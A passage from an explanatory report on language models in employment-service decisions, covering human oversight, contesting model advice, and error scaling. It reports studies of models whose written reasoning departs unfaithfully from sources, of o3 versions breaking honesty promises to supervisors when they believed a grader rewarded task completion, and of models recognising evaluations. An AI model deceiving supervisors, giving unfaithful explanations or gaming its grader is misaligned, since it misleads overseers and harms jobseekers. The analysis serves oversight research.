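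Language models make the second condition harder to judge, because a caseworker who reads only the model's summary of a file is checking the model's advice against text the model wrote. Simple explanations can also mislead. In one study cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Another study it cites found that simple explanations of difficult tasks could reduce over-reliance. Because these findings differ, an agency has to test its explanations on its own staff.

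The EDPS suggests having a second person review critical decisions, in addition to recording a person's own judgement first, as the Fribourg pilot did. It also describes how airport security keeps screeners alert by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images and telling screeners straight away whether they spotted them. An employment service could do the same by planting mistakes in a language model's summaries.

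Oversight can work when staff add something the tool lacks. *Better Together?* reports a randomised trial in American child protection in which some teams could consult a risk score and were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injuries among the reported children fell by 29%, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. With the score summarising a family's history, staff paid more attention to the new allegation, which the score did not cover. They had also helped to design the tool and knew what it left out.

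That trial tested a score from 1 to 20, and the team still did the reasoning. A written recommendation would probably have discussed the allegation too, and might have replaced some of the reasoning that made the staff useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable they are. Success with a score is therefore weak evidence that staff will oversee a language model equally well.

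### Contesting an answer that can change

Once the Polish ministry released its points, anyone with a copy of their answers could add up their own score. Jobseekers cannot check a language model's advice this way. The model normally generates each word partly at random, so the same file can produce different advice each time. An agency can remove most of that randomness and keep using one version of the model, but a slight change in wording may still alter the answer. Publishing the billions of numbers inside the model would not help a jobseeker find a mistake.

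The obvious substitute, the model's own explanation, can be a plausible justification that had little to do with its answer. This includes the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined the written reasoning of three older models that were supposed to follow a source document. With one group of documents, 65% of a Claude model's reasoning texts justified departing from the source, for example on the grounds that it was misinformation. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning that it had done so. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful to the source in 81% of its reasoning texts.

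A jobseeker who reads that the model rejected a doctor's letter as unreliable can object, but one whose explanation never mentions the letter may not realise that the model ignored it. Newer models may be more reliable, but outsiders have limited means of checking. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests, but run and report them differently.

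A better way to find out what influenced an answer is to change the file and see whether the answer changes. Take the invented Austrian man with the 200-day spell of unemployment. If a language model had recommended little support for him, the agency could run his file 100 times as it stands, 100 times with the spell shortened to 100 days, and 100 times without an adviser's note that he seemed unmotivated. The results might look like this:

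| File | Recommends little support | Recommends more support |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 30 |
| Shorter spell of unemployment | 25 | 75 |
| No note about motivation | 69 | 31 |

The length of his unemployment clearly affects the result, while the note hardly does, so an explanation from the model that cited his motivation would be wrong. He has a separate ground for complaint, because the first row shows that the same facts would have led to a better result three times in ten.

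*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) makes a related argument about conventional machine learning. Much research on explanations is about "recourse", which means telling people what to change about themselves to get a better result. This assumes that the original decision was right, but someone who contests a decision needs evidence that it was wrong. One kind of evidence is that other, equally well-supported models give a different prediction. In the German study, two similarly accurate models often flagged different people, which suggests that such evidence would be common.

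Jobseekers can't run these tests themselves. The agency would have to keep the original file, the instructions it gave the model, the exact model version and the model's answer, and be able to run that version again months later. If the supplier withdraws that version, the agency can only test a replacement. Article 86 of the AI Act may entitle people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, but a court that wants to verify the explanation will need this material.

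An agency could avoid part of the problem by dividing the work. A language model could read documents and propose entries such as "unemployed for 200 days", the jobseeker could confirm them, and a published formula could calculate the score. The jobseeker could still recompute the score, but the agency would lose some of the model's ability to consider circumstances that don't fit a form.

If an agency uses a second language model to review complaints, that model may repeat a mistake in the first decision if it sees that decision. *Grounded but Not Immune*, a 2026 study of AI systems that judge other work, found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change the AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. The agency could withhold the first decision from the model until its review is complete, and should give the jobseeker access to a person who can change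 the result.

### Goals that officials choose and goals that models learn

The Polish ministry recorded its chosen group sizes in internal reports, and AMS wrote down its employment targets. People could object to these goals once they had the documents. Documents can also show what a language model's developers wanted and how they trained it, but training may have taught the model to pursue something else.

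Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model act the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. Their test has three steps:

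1. Make two copies of a model. Train one on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leaders prefer honesty. Train the other on documents stating the reverse.
2. Give both copies a task in which the model can succeed only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor.
3. Compare how often they break it. The more a model's behaviour follows what it believes the grader wants, the larger the difference.

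They applied the test to an earlier and a later stage of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Tests of coding style showed a similar trend on average across 14 evaluations, though its strength varied. In a separate experiment, a model trained to cheat on its tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences as the unmodified version.

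The o3 versions had received no safety training, and the documents were written to give them false beliefs, so the 87% does not estimate how often a released model would break a promise. The later version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents. Most of the gap therefore comes from the other copy, which became much more honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Controlling what a model thinks is rewarded may therefore make it more honest, but it is worrying that its honesty could depend on that belief.

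A regression such as AMAS has no beliefs about who is checking it and gives the same score for the same data whether or not it is being audited, so auditors may misjudge it for other reasons but not because it recognised the audit. A model that tries to please its grader might perform well in an agency's tests because it recognises them as tests. Højmark and colleagues show examples of this, which is why they instilled the beliefs through training instead of stating them in the instructions. An employment service that buys a finished model usually couldn't do such training itself and would depend on the developer or an independent evaluator.

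The Polish manager who told staff to "pick raisins" is a closer parallel to modern AI systems than the Polish formula is. Like the later o3 version, the manager responded to what was being measured, in this case by the ministry. The parallel is limited because people have wages, careers and a professional conscience, and similar behaviour doesn't prove similar motives.

The older lesson about choosing a target still applies. If a developer rewards a job-search assistant for getting people off benefits quickly, it may learn to push them towards jobs that don't last. Rewarding it for jobseekers' satisfaction may teach it to be encouraging when someone needs to hear that an occupation is disappearing. In Rhode Island, compulsory meetings reduced time on benefits much more than they increased employment, so an agency has to decide which of these outcomes it wants before rewarding either. It then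 has to find out whether the model learned that goal.

### Would better models help?

Some of the old tools' problems came from their crudeness. A language model can read a caseworker's notes about things those tools left out, such as debt or homelessness. It can also ask a follow-up question in the jobseeker's own language and explain a decision in plain words, and it might help someone write an appeal.

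The Los Angeles experiment suggests that more accurate advice should reduce mistakes even if staff remain poor at spotting them. Advice from a model might also make staff more consistent. In the Colorado trial, two officials who said the model often suggested topics they would have missed wrote better questions with it, which appeared to close the gap between them and their colleagues. Two people are too few to establish the effect, but it would matter to claimants whose result depends on who handles their file.

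Better models would not make future hiring predictable from a jobseeker's file, or settle whether the worst-off should come first.

The case against relying on better models begins with their reach. Individual caseworkers make different mistakes, while a shared model can make the same one in every office. Robodebt showed how quickly one wrong assumption can spread, even without AI. People also become less vigilant when a system rarely fails, as the EDPS points out, so better models may leave reviewers less likely to notice the remaining errors. The following figures are invented:

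| | Decisions a year | Errors by the system | Share that reviewers catch | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 50% | 5,000 |
| Better system, same use | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 10% | 900 |
| Better system, wider use | 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | 10% | 9,000 |

In the second row, reviewers are much worse at their job, but jobseekers are still far better off. In the third, the better system is so cheap and convenient that the agency uses it for ten times as many decisions, and more people suffer a mistake than before. The table leaves out any errors people made when they handled the extra 900,000 decisions alone. If they were wrong more than about 0.4% of the time, the wider use would still reduce the total number of mistakes. Whether wider use does harm therefore depends on how accurate the old method was, which agencies have seldom measured.

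Careful review also takes time. Caseworkers in Los Angeles took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, and Colorado's officials saved almost no time. An agency that expects large savings may have to shorten the review to get them. It could instead check a sample of decisions, but the EDPS warns that these checks come after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may have no immediate way to correct a mistake.

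Once someone finds a shared mistake, an agency can correct it everywhere. To find such mistakes early, the agency could start with a few offices, plant known errors to measure how many its staff miss, and extend the system only when it estimates that fewer mistakes go uncorrected than under the old method. It would also need to keep enough experienced caseworkers to handle cases without the model, both to provide that comparison and to take over if the model has to be switched off.
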